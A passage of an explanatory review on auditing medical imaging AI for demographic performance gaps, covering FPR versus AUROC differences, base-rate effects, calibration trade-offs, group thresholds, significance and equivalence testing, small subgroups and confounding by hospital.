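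The results by sex were similar. The gap in AUROC was not significant for any model in four of the five datasets. The exception was PadChest, where it was significant for eight of 54 models. Seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. The FPR gap was significant for many more models:

| Dataset | Models with a significant sex gap in FPR |
|---|---|
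| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr-CXR | 36 of 90 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0 of 54 |

A group with a lower FPR was not necessarily served better, because it often had lower sensitivity too. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The evidence is much weaker in CheXpert, where this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. The sex with the lower FPR also had the lower sensitivity in 102 models in MIMIC-CXR and 87 in CheXpert, compared with about 59 expected in each.

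The trade-off was large for some patients. For Hispanic patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13% of images without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients under 40. But the models detected a median of only 50% of findings in these Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in the White patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested group differences from nine published studies. Their test was approximate because they had only the results for each group. Only one of 34 differences in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR. In one of the studies, dermatologists showed the same pattern, so it is not unique to AI.

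### Could the AUROC gaps be real but too small to detect?

A gap may exist even if it is not statistically significant. To count as significant, a race gap in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert, even before correction for the number of models tested. The difference of 0.07 between lighter and darker skin in the pooled skin-lesion studies would have fallen short of the MIMIC-CXR cut-off.

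A ranking difference of that size could produce most of the FPR gap by itself. Suppose that in a third group, patients with the disease have the same scores as in group A, but healthy patients' scores are 0.4 higher. At a threshold of 1.0, this group's FPR is 0.12 higher than group A's, about the median gap in MIMIC-CXR. Its AUROC is 0.07 lower, a difference the test could easily have missed.

The best evidence for a shift in scores is therefore that low FPR and low sensitivity tend to occur in the same group. Worse ranking would not produce this pattern, because it tends to raise the FPR, lower sensitivity, or both. The evidence is strong for MIMIC-CXR, but the question is still open for race in CheXpert.

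A shift should also produce gaps in sensitivity, but none of the race gaps in sensitivity was significant. A likely reason is the small number of cases. As *KAISEN* points out, only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so the estimate for even a large group is imprecise if few of its patients have the condition.

Changing the encoder did not remove the FPR gap. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models from 22 encoders that they trained themselves and one with random settings. None had a significant race gap in AUROC in either hospital. The median FPR gap within hospitals was 0.089 for encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of each racial group, and 0.093 for the encoder with random settings. This suggests that balancing an encoder's training data is not enough to remove the gap. Balanced data could still help,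 because the classifiers on top of the encoders were trained on the unbalanced images.

### Measures that depend on the base rate

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and FPR only from patients without it, so neither calculation uses the group's base rate. Many other measures combine patients with and without the disease, and their values change with the base rate even if sensitivity and FPR stay the same.

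Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct. F1 combines precision and sensitivity as 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in two groups of 1,000 patients:

| Result | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
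| Precision | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy (share of all results that are correct) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 5.3% | 1.2% |

The group with the lower base rate scores worse on precision and F1 but better on accuracy and on how often a negative result is correct. This is why the groups' ranking reversed in the underdiagnosis study.

These measures are still useful because a patient with a positive result needs to know how likely it is to be right, and a clinic needs to know how many false alarms to expect. But a gap in precision between two groups does not show that the model detects disease less well in one of them. Accuracy can have the same problem. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin-cancer model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because of their base rates, while its AUROC did not differ significantly.

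The precision-recall curve has the same weakness. It plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall, at every threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, especially when a disease is rare. A model that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so its area is about 0.20 in one group and 0.05 in the other. An area of 0.30 would be a modest improvement on guessing in the first group and a large one in the second.

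Sutariya and Petersen's software includes a version of the curve that rescales both axes. The rescaled precision is (precision − base rate) ÷ ((1 − base rate) × precision). This reduces to 1 − (false positive rate ÷ sensitivity), which does not depend on the base rate, so in the example it is 0.875 in both groups.

The base rate can also affect the choice of threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 across all patients. Under that rule, the same model could have a different threshold, and different error rates, in a hospital with a higher or lower share of sick patients.

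The most extreme case is demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive results to the same share of every group. In *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022) imagine two groups of 20 patients, one with eight cases of a disease and the other with four. A perfect model would violate demographic parity because it would flag 40% of one group and 20% of the other. For diseases that are more common in some groups, they recommend comparing sensitivity instead.

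### Measures that depend on the number of patients

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a model's calibration in one number. To calculate it, a tester sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and compares each bin's mean prediction with the share of its patients who have the condition. ECE is the average size of these differences, giving more weight to bins with more patients.

Even if the predictions are perfect, the observed share in each bin will be a little above or below the predicted risk by chance. The calculation ignores the direction of these errors, so they cannot cancel out, and they are larger in bins with few patients. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a tenth of patients a risk of 5%, a tenth a risk of 15%, and so on up to 95%. Its ECE will be about 0.10 in a group of 100 patients and 0.01 in a group of 10,000, so the smaller group would appear ten times worse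 served.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) can be too high for small groups, which is a problem when comparing groups. Sutariya and Petersen consider ECE unsuitable for such comparisons and offer a corrected measure. *KAISEN* calculates ECE with two ways of drawing the bins and checks whether they agree, but a small group's ECE can be too high under both. Another safeguard is to compare the smaller group's ECE with the ECEs of random samples of the same size from the larger group.

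### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in every group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women. The model predicts a risk of 80% for 40 women whose true risk is 90% and ten men whose true risk is 40%. It predicts a risk of 20% for the other ten women, whose true risk is 60%, and the other 40 men, whose true risk is 10%. Both predictions are correct on average. But if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, they will treat ten men whose true risk is below that cut-off and fail to treat ten women whose true risk is above it.

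Calibrating the model separately for men and women would solve that problem, but when base rates differ, it generally rules out equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this for average scores. When base rates differ, a model calibrated in two groups generally cannot give both groups the same average score both among people with the condition and among people without it.

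Let p be a group's base rate, D the mean score of patients with the disease and H the mean score of healthy patients. The mean score of the whole group is then pD + (1 − p)H. If the model is calibrated, this must equal p, which gives p = H ÷ (1 − D + H). Two groups with the same D and H must therefore have the same base rate. The formula is undefined only when D is 1 and H is 0, meaning that the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

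In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found a related conflict for decisions made at a threshold. She studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had criticised it because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

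Both could be right because the base rates differed: 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Chouldechova showed that the measures are linked by one equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same sensitivity. In the medical example, the model had a precision of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 0.80 at a base rate of 20%. Keeping both figures the same at a base rate of 5% would require reducing the FPR from 0.10 to 0.02.

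Correct risk estimates can therefore cause a score shift. Suppose signs of disease are equally clear on the images of two groups, and the image scores in both follow the pattern of group A. One group has a base rate of 20% and the other has a base rate of 5%. A calibrated model combines the image score with the base rate, so a patient in the second group needs stronger signs of disease to reach the same predicted risk. If doctors act on any risk of 20% or more, the results are:

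| Result | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Image score needed for a 20% risk | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| FPR | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The model estimates every patient's risk correctly, but someone with the disease is half as likely to be caught in the second group.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

The obvious remedy for a score shift is to set a separate threshold for each group. Bernhardt and colleagues list threshold adjustment among the ways to correct gaps that arise from differences in age or base rates. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing the threshold works.

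The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the shift in scores has nothing to do with risk. Suppose groups A and B both have a base rate of 20%, and group B's scores are higher only because of a difference in X-ray equipment. With thresholds of 0.75 for group A and 1.25 for group B, both groups have a sensitivity of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23. If a missed case does as much harm as four false alarms, total harm falls slightly, by about 3%, in each group compared with a shared threshold of 1.0. The separate thresholds therefore close the gaps in both sensitivity and FPR without levelling down.

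When the shift reflects a real difference in base rates, separate thresholds are harder to justify. In the calibrated example, equalising the error rates at the first group's level would mean acting on a risk of 20% in the first group and 5% in the second. A patient with a 10% risk would then get further tests in the second group but not in the first. Among 1,000 patients in the second group, doctors would catch 19 more cases and raise 180 more false alarms, more than nine for each extra case. A threshold of 20% implies that they accept at most four false alarms for each case caught, so by that standard equalising the error rates would harm the second group, which it is supposed to help.

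Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when base rates differ, because missing more of one group's sick patients still puts its members at a disadvantage. This objection is reasonable if the 20% threshold undervalues early diagnosis, but then doctors should lower the threshold for everyone, which would also help patients in the first group.

Even so, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues oppose separate thresholds, mainly for practical reasons. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately. If a developer aims for a sensitivity of 0.80 using only 20 patients with the disease, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. Overlapping groups also multiply the number of thresholds. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and three types of insurance would require 120 thresholds.

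Race adds another difficulty because its boundaries are partly social, and people may describe their race differently at different times. A hospital would also need to know each patient's group to interpret the score.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can't always equalise both underdiagnosis and false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold. If two groups' curves don't meet at a clinically useful point, a developer can match both rates only by adding random errors for the better-served group. A developer can easily equalise underdiagnosis alone, but that may leave a large gap in false alarms.

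Biased labels would undermine any threshold, whether shared or separate. Suppose doctors have missed 20 of 100 sick patients in one group and recorded them as healthy. If a model correctly flags all 100, the test will count 20 of them as false positives. A developer who then raises that group's threshold to reduce its FPR will make the model miss patients the doctors missed. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the most effective remedy is to have experts relabel the images.

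Thresholds need not depend on race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. A hospital knows the view of every image, so it can apply these thresholds without classifying patients by race.

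## How much of a measured gap is chance?

Before changing a threshold to close a gap, a developer should check whether chance could explain it. Even if a model serves every group equally well, the groups' measured results will almost always differ, because each comes from a limited number of patients.

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 0.80 in every group, and each group has 50 patients with the disease. The model would catch 40 on average, but by chance it might catch 37 in one group and 43 in another. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) = 0.057. With two groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity is 1.13 standard errors, or about 0.06. Adding groups makes an unusually high or low result more likely, so the expected gap rises to 2.06 standard errors with four groups and 2.85 with eight.

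| Patients with the disease in each group | Expected gap with two groups | With four groups | With eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If the true sensitivity is 0.80 in all eight groups, and each group has 50 patients with the condition, the lowest measured sensitivity will average about 0.72.

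A tester who ignores chance can draw the wrong conclusion about which attribute matters. If 400 patients with the disease are split by sex into two groups of about 200, the expected gap from chance alone is 0.03. If the same patients are split into eight equal age bands, it is 0.16, so the model's performance would seem to vary much more by age than by sex. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that chance inflates all six of the summary measures they examined, including the gap, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

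One proposed correction estimates the variance of the true results by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured results. This works because, on average, the measured variance is the sum of the other two. For example, suppose four groups each include 50 patients with the disease, and a model catches 35, 39, 42 and 44 of them. The sensitivities run from 0.70 to 0.88, a gap of 0.18. Their variance is 0.0061 (dividing by one less than the number of groups), and the average squared standard error is 0.0031. Chance could therefore account for about half of the variance, and the correction lowers the standard deviation from 0.078 to 0.055.

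### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

The gap itself has no equally simple correction, but a tester can estimate how large a gap chance would produce. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for their chest X-ray models in six steps:

1. Measure each group's result on the full test set, and subtract the lowest from the highest. This is the observed gap.
2. Draw patients at random from the test set until the sample has as many patients as the original. Put each patient back after drawing them, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and include all of a patient's images each time.
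3. Calculate each group's result in this new sample, and subtract the same group's result from step 1. This is called recentring. It removes the measured differences between the groups and leaves only chance variation.
4. Subtract the lowest recentred value from the highest. Repeat the process 1,000 times and take the mean, which is the gap expected by chance.
5. Count how often the recentred gap is at least as large as the observed gap. That share is the p-value, after adding one to both the count and the total so that it can't be zero.
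6. Correct the p-values for the number of tests.

In the example with four groups of 50, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.18 or more roughly one time in seven. By the usual 5% standard, the gap would have to reach about 0.21 to count as significant.

Recentring is easy to leave out, but the results are misleading without it. A gap measured as the highest value minus the lowest can't be negative, so a 95% range from resamples that aren't recentred will almost always exclude zero, even when there is no real gap. For example, one of the models detects a collapsed lung using RAD-DINO, an image encoder for chest X-rays. With patients from both hospitals combined, its AUROC differed by 0.041 between racial groups, and the range without recentring was 0.017 to 0.112. The proper test gave a corrected p-value of 0.54, so chance could explain the gap. The same model's FPR was 34% for Asian patients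 and 11% for Hispanic patients. That gap of 23 percentage points was clearly real, because chance would produce a gap of only about 3 points.

Lum and colleagues found the same problem with their corrected variance. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance and calculated 95% intervals by resampling. In 1,000 simulations, none of the intervals contained the true variance of zero, because resampling adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the data. When they subtracted roughly twice the usual sampling variance, the intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time. When true performance differed between groups, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% without any correction.

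The last step is necessary because a tester who runs many tests will find some "significant" gaps by luck. If none of 117 models has a real gap, about six will still have a p-value below 0.05. There are several ways to correct for this. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200:

| Correction | Rule | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 | 1 |
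| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest p-value that is no more than 0.05 × its rank ÷ 5, and accept it and all smaller ones | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds more real gaps, but a reader can be less sure that any particular gap it flags is real.

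The number of resamples also matters because it limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 resamples, the minimum is about 0.001. Lotfinia and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 416 chest X-ray models together, so with that minimum, no model's gap could count as significant unless at least nine models' gaps did. Their finding of no significant racial gap in AUROC is therefore weaker evidence about any single model than about the models as a whole. More resamples would have removed this limit.

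### Counting patients instead of images

Many test sets contain several images of the same patient. If a model mistakes an old scar for pneumonia on one X-ray, it will probably make the same mistake on the next, so the second image adds little information. The MIMIC-CXR test set used by Lotfinia and colleagues has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, about four per patient.

To measure the effect, they shuffled the recorded races among the patients, so that any remaining gap between "racial groups" was due to chance. They did this 100 times and tested models for 13 findings, using two encoders. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time:

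| Measure | Resampling patients | Treating images as independent |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |

Treating images as independent produced a false alarm in about half of the FPR tests. FPR is probably affected most because most X-rays don't show any given finding, so each patient contributes more images to FPR than to sensitivity. Resampling patients worked much better, although it still produced slightly too many false alarms for sensitivity and AUROC.

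For the real patient groups, the FPR gap expected by chance was 2.1 times as large when resampling patients as when treating each image as independent. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the images provided less than a quarter of the information that the same number of independent images would have. A published FPR gap may therefore be much less convincing when judged by the number of patients than by the number of images.

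### Confidence intervals and permutation tests for small groups

A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. If a tester repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly in small groups. If a model catches all ten patients with the disease, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, even though ten patients are too few to show that the model is perfect. Wilson's method instead gives the range of true sensitivities that could plausibly have produced the result, in this case 0.72 to 1.00. If the model catches eight of the ten, Wilson's interval is 0.49 to 0.94. *A statistical framework for identifying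 subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that Wald intervals contained the true value too rarely in groups of fewer than about 100 patients.

The meval toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen calculates confidence intervals for sensitivity and other proportions with Wilson's method. For AUROC it normally uses DeLong's method, but it switches to Newcombe's for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups with an AUROC of exactly 1, because DeLong's intervals are unreliable in both cases.

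Testing the difference between two groups is more reliable than comparing their intervals by eye. If a model catches 120 of 150 patients in one group and 105 of 150 in another, the intervals are 0.73 to 0.86 and 0.62 to 0.77. They overlap, but the difference is significant (p = 0.046).

To check whether a difference is statistically significant, meval uses a permutation test. The basic version shuffles the group labels among the patients many times and recalculates the difference after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original. The method works for any performance measure, but shuffling treats the groups as alike in every way. Two groups can have the same average result and still differ in base rate or in how much results vary from patient to patient.

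Suppose a model that outlines organs has the same true mean Dice score in two groups. Group A has 900 patients and a standard deviation of 0.05, while group B has 100 patients and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference in means is 0.015. Shuffling the group labels spreads group B's variable results across both groups, so the shuffled differences have a standard error of only 0.007. The test would find a significant difference about 36% of the time instead of 5%. If the larger group had the more variable results, the test would almost never give a false alarm but would miss many real gaps.

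DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that a tester can fix this by dividing each difference by its own standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle. This step, called studentizing, puts the real and shuffled differences on the same scale in large samples, even when the groups differ in other ways. *Randomization Inference* (2024) tried the studentized test on samples of 100 people from a US earnings survey and found that its error rate stayed approximately correct as the share of men varied. Sutariya and Petersen adopted this test for meval, with Holm's correction.

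The meval toolbox compares each group with patients who differ from it on every defining attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, rather than with everyone else. A significant result could therefore reflect sex, age or the combination. Making only one comparison per group keeps the number of tests manageable. With 120 groups, this takes 120 tests, while comparing every pair would take 7,140.

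### When a test is too weak to find a gap

A statistical test can also miss a real gap. If a model's true sensitivity is 0.80 in one group and 0.70 in another, and each group has 50 patients with the disease, a standard test will find a significant difference only about 21% of the time. This percentage is the test's power. When power is this low, a developer's report of "no significant difference" is little evidence that the model is equally sensitive in both groups.

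Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. If sensitivity is 0.80 in the better-served group, the smallest gap that a test can detect with this power is:

| Patients with the disease in each group | Smallest detectable gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

At a base rate of 5%, a group would need 20,000 patients to have 1,000 with the disease. Correcting for multiple tests makes the smallest detectable gap even larger.

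Lotfinia and colleagues measured the power of their test by shuffling race again and then adding random noise to the smallest group's scores, which made the model rank those patients less well. Before correction for multiple tests, the test detected the gap 25% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. The groups were smaller in their skin and eye datasets, where none of the 56 AUROC gaps was significant. The eye test set had only 104 Hispanic patients, so a gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients typically had to exceed 0.097 to be significant.

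Low power is common. When *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compared how well two clinical prediction models ranked patients within each of 156 groups, only 57 groups had enough patients for an adequately powered test. Power also depends on the test. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that a permutation test had low power whatever the size of the smaller group. A fluctuation test, which looks for systematic shifts in a model's errors, still had high power when the smaller group made up a fifth of the sample.

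The number of significant gaps can therefore depend more on group sizes than on the model. *KAISEN* used artificial data for 16 diseases and 15 patient attributes, and counted how many diseases had a significant gap for each attribute. The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was only 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when each gap was divided by the smallest gap the test could detect. According to the paper, an audit that finds no problem looks the same whether the gap is absent, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

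### Showing that a gap is small

A tester can use an equivalence test to show that a model serves two groups about equally. While an ordinary test assumes there is no gap until the data show otherwise, an equivalence test assumes the gap is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, such as 0.05. The model passes only if the data rule out a gap that large, which in practice means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

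*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a paper on insurance, explains why an equivalence test is better for audits than an ordinary significance test. An ordinary test misses serious gaps when the dataset is small and flags trivial gaps when it is very large. For example, with 100,000 patients with the disease in each group, a difference in sensitivity of half a percentage point would be statistically significant. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points would correctly pass that model, and it would not pass a model merely because the dataset was small.

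The drawback is the number of patients required. If true sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly:

| Margin | Patients with the disease in each group | All patients in each group, at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 270 | 5,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,100 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 6,900 | 137,000 |

With 50 diseased patients in each group, the 90% interval extends about 0.13 on either side of the measured difference. The model could not pass with a margin of 0.10 even if it caught 40 of the 50 in each group.

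*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* applies the method to healthcare models, using cancer care as its example. It concludes that a study often can't have adequate power for every performance measure. It recommends choosing the main measures and margins in advance, according to which errors do the most harm, and recruiting enough patients to test them. Its margin is the four-fifths rule, the same minimum ratio of 0.8 that the study of hospital falls used. This margin is lenient for sensitivity, because a model that caught 80% of cases in one group and 65% in another could pass. The researchers say other applications may need stricter margins.

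Equivalence tests put the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable for a claim that a model is fair. However, a failure is not always evidence of unfairness. A rare group may never have enough patients for the model to pass, and refusing to use the model for them could deny them a tool that works. For such groups, the confidence interval is more useful than a pass or fail because it shows how badly the model might perform.

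### Groups defined by several attributes

Groups become small quickly when a tester combines attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Even if a model were right about all six Hispanic women over 80, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be as low as 61%.

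Testers often leave out groups below a minimum size. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, and required at least ten patients or images in each age or sex group and at least five in each image-quality group. A minimum of ten does not make a group's result reliable. If a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in two groups of ten, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.14 between their measured accuracies. With two groups of five, the average gap is 0.19. Sensitivity is even less certain, because a group of ten may include only one or two people with the disease. Most of the groups in *FOCUS* were probably much larger than the minimum, since it divided patients at the median age, and Restrepo and colleagues present the gaps as descriptive diagnostics.

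A higher minimum would exclude more of the groups that a tester most needs to check. Testers can instead borrow strength, which means using results from similar groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest version moves each group's result towards the overall average, and moves small groups' results further. Suppose overall sensitivity is 0.80 and true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.05 across groups. If a model catches five of ten patients with the condition in one group, the adjusted estimate is about 0.76. If it catches 100 of 200, the estimate is 0.57, because a result that low is much less likely to be due to chance in a larger group.

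In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) built a second statistical model to predict the scores that the medical model gives to patients of each age, sex and race, with and without the condition. They then calculated AUROC and other measures from the predicted scores. This let the estimate for older Black women draw on data from other older patients, Black patients and women. To check the method, they took samples of 5,000 from a dataset of 96,229 hospital admissions and compared their estimates with the results in the full data. Their estimates were often more accurate than those from the usual method, especially for small groups. But the estimates could be worse than the usual ones if the second model was too simple, and the confidence intervals were slightly too narrow.

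Herlihy and colleagues predicted each group's performance directly, using a regression with a term for each attribute and each combination of attributes, such as Hispanic women over 80. A penalty shrinks terms that the data don't support. With no penalty, the method gives each group's ordinary result, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. They set the penalty by testing how well the regression predicted held-out data.

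On the diabetes data, this method was more accurate than both the ordinary method and Miller and colleagues' method, and the improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Simpler ways of moving results towards the average did almost as well. The method's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The researchers still found no detectable variation between groups in the share of readmitted patients the model missed. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model served the groups equally.

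Borrowing strength is less accurate for a group whose results differ from those of similar groups, which is a serious weakness because testers are often looking for such groups. If the model in the earlier example really caught only half of the patients in the group of ten, the adjusted estimate of 0.76 would hide the problem. Moving every group's estimate towards the average also tends to make the gaps between groups look smaller, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method can complicate comparisons between groups. A tester should therefore report the unadjusted result and the number of patients beside the adjusted estimate.

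Collecting more data from small groups gives more reliable estimates. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 0.10 takes about 60 patients with the disease. Sutariya and Petersen balanced the racial groups in their chest X-ray test set by selecting up to 35 positive images for each label in each group instead of sampling patients at random. With a test set like this, a tester must reweight the results to find the model's average performance in the hospital's actual population.

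## Does a gap come from the model or from who is in each group?

A gap that is too large to be chance can still have several causes. Groups of patients usually differ in more than the attribute that defines them, and some of those differences affect how well a model appears to work. Statisticians call such a difference a confounder. The main sources of a gap are:

| Source | How it can create a gap |
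|---|---|
| Disease severity | One group reaches hospital later, with larger tumours that are easier to find. |
| Base rate | A disease is rarer in one group, which lowers precision and shifts calibrated scores. |
| Age | Older patients often have several illnesses, which can make each one harder to see. |
| Hospital | One group mostly attends a hospital where the model works less well. |
| Equipment | The model handles images from one manufacturer's scanners badly. |
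| X-ray view | One group has more bedside X-rays, which are usually less clear. |
| Label errors | Doctors missed more disease in one group, so its recorded diagnoses are less accurate. |
| The model itself | Developers had too few training images from one group. |

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, counted the sources of bias named in published studies. Unrepresentative data made up 38% of the instances, the design of the algorithm 21%, and labels 19%. According to the review, these figures show how often researchers reported each source, not how much of any gap it caused.

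The sources of a gap also overlap. Most patients stand for a chest X-ray, with the beam passing from back to front, but those too ill to stand often have one taken from front to back in bed. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, points out that the view therefore reflects both the imaging technique and how ill the patient is. Either could cause a performance gap between the two views.

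Equipment can matter more than demographics. *A4-MR* (2026) describes a model for MRI scans whose results on a large Alzheimer's dataset did not differ significantly by sex or age. The make of scanner was the only consistent source of disparity. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue on mammograms. Its sensitivity was between 91% and 92% for all three makes of machine, but its false positive rate was 7% for Fujifilm, 10% for Hologic and 17% for GE. Hospitals with different machines may also have had different kinds of patients, which may explain part of this gap.

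### How pooling hospitals creates a gap

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 at hospital 1 and 0.70 at hospital 2, whichever group a patient belongs to. Groups A and B each have 200 patients with the disease, but most of group A goes to hospital 1 and most of group B goes to hospital 2:

| Cases caught | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 144 of 160 (0.90) | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 172 of 200 (0.86) |
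| Group B | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 112 of 160 (0.70) | 148 of 200 (0.74) |

There is no gap within either hospital, but the pooled data show one of 0.12 because the model works less well at hospital 2 and most of group B goes there. Collecting more images of group B from hospital 1 would probably not close the gap.

Pooling hospitals can create a gap in AUROC even if the model ranks both groups equally well within each hospital, because the pooled AUROC also compares patients from different hospitals. Suppose AUROC is 0.856 for both groups at each hospital, as in the earlier bell-curve example, but hospital 2's equipment raises every score by 1. If half of group A's sick patients and half of its healthy ones are at hospital 2, group A's pooled AUROC is 0.83. If 80% of group B's sick patients but only 20% of its healthy ones are at hospital 2, group B's pooled AUROC is 0.91. The model seems to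 rank group B better only because, in that group, the hospital helps to predict who is ill.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how much pooling matters for their 117 chest X-ray models. The table shows how many models had a significant gap in AUROC. For the last two columns, the researchers calculated the gap within each hospital, or within each age band at each hospital, and tested the average.

| Attribute | All hospitals pooled | Within hospitals | Within hospitals and age bands |
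|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 65 | 59 | 0 |
| Age | 101 | 64 | |

The racial mix differed greatly between the two US hospitals. All 552 Hispanic test patients were from MIMIC-CXR, as were 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients were from CheXpert. A racial gap in the pooled data could therefore be a gap between hospitals, and Lotfinia and colleagues recommend reporting each hospital separately.

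However, the drop from 40 models to none doesn't prove that the hospitals caused the gap in AUROC. In MIMIC-CXR alone, the median gap was 0.060, about the same as the 0.059 in the pooled data. But the gap expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046 because there were fewer patients, so a real gap may have remained that the test could no longer detect. In CheXpert, the median gap was 0.034, almost exactly what chance would produce.

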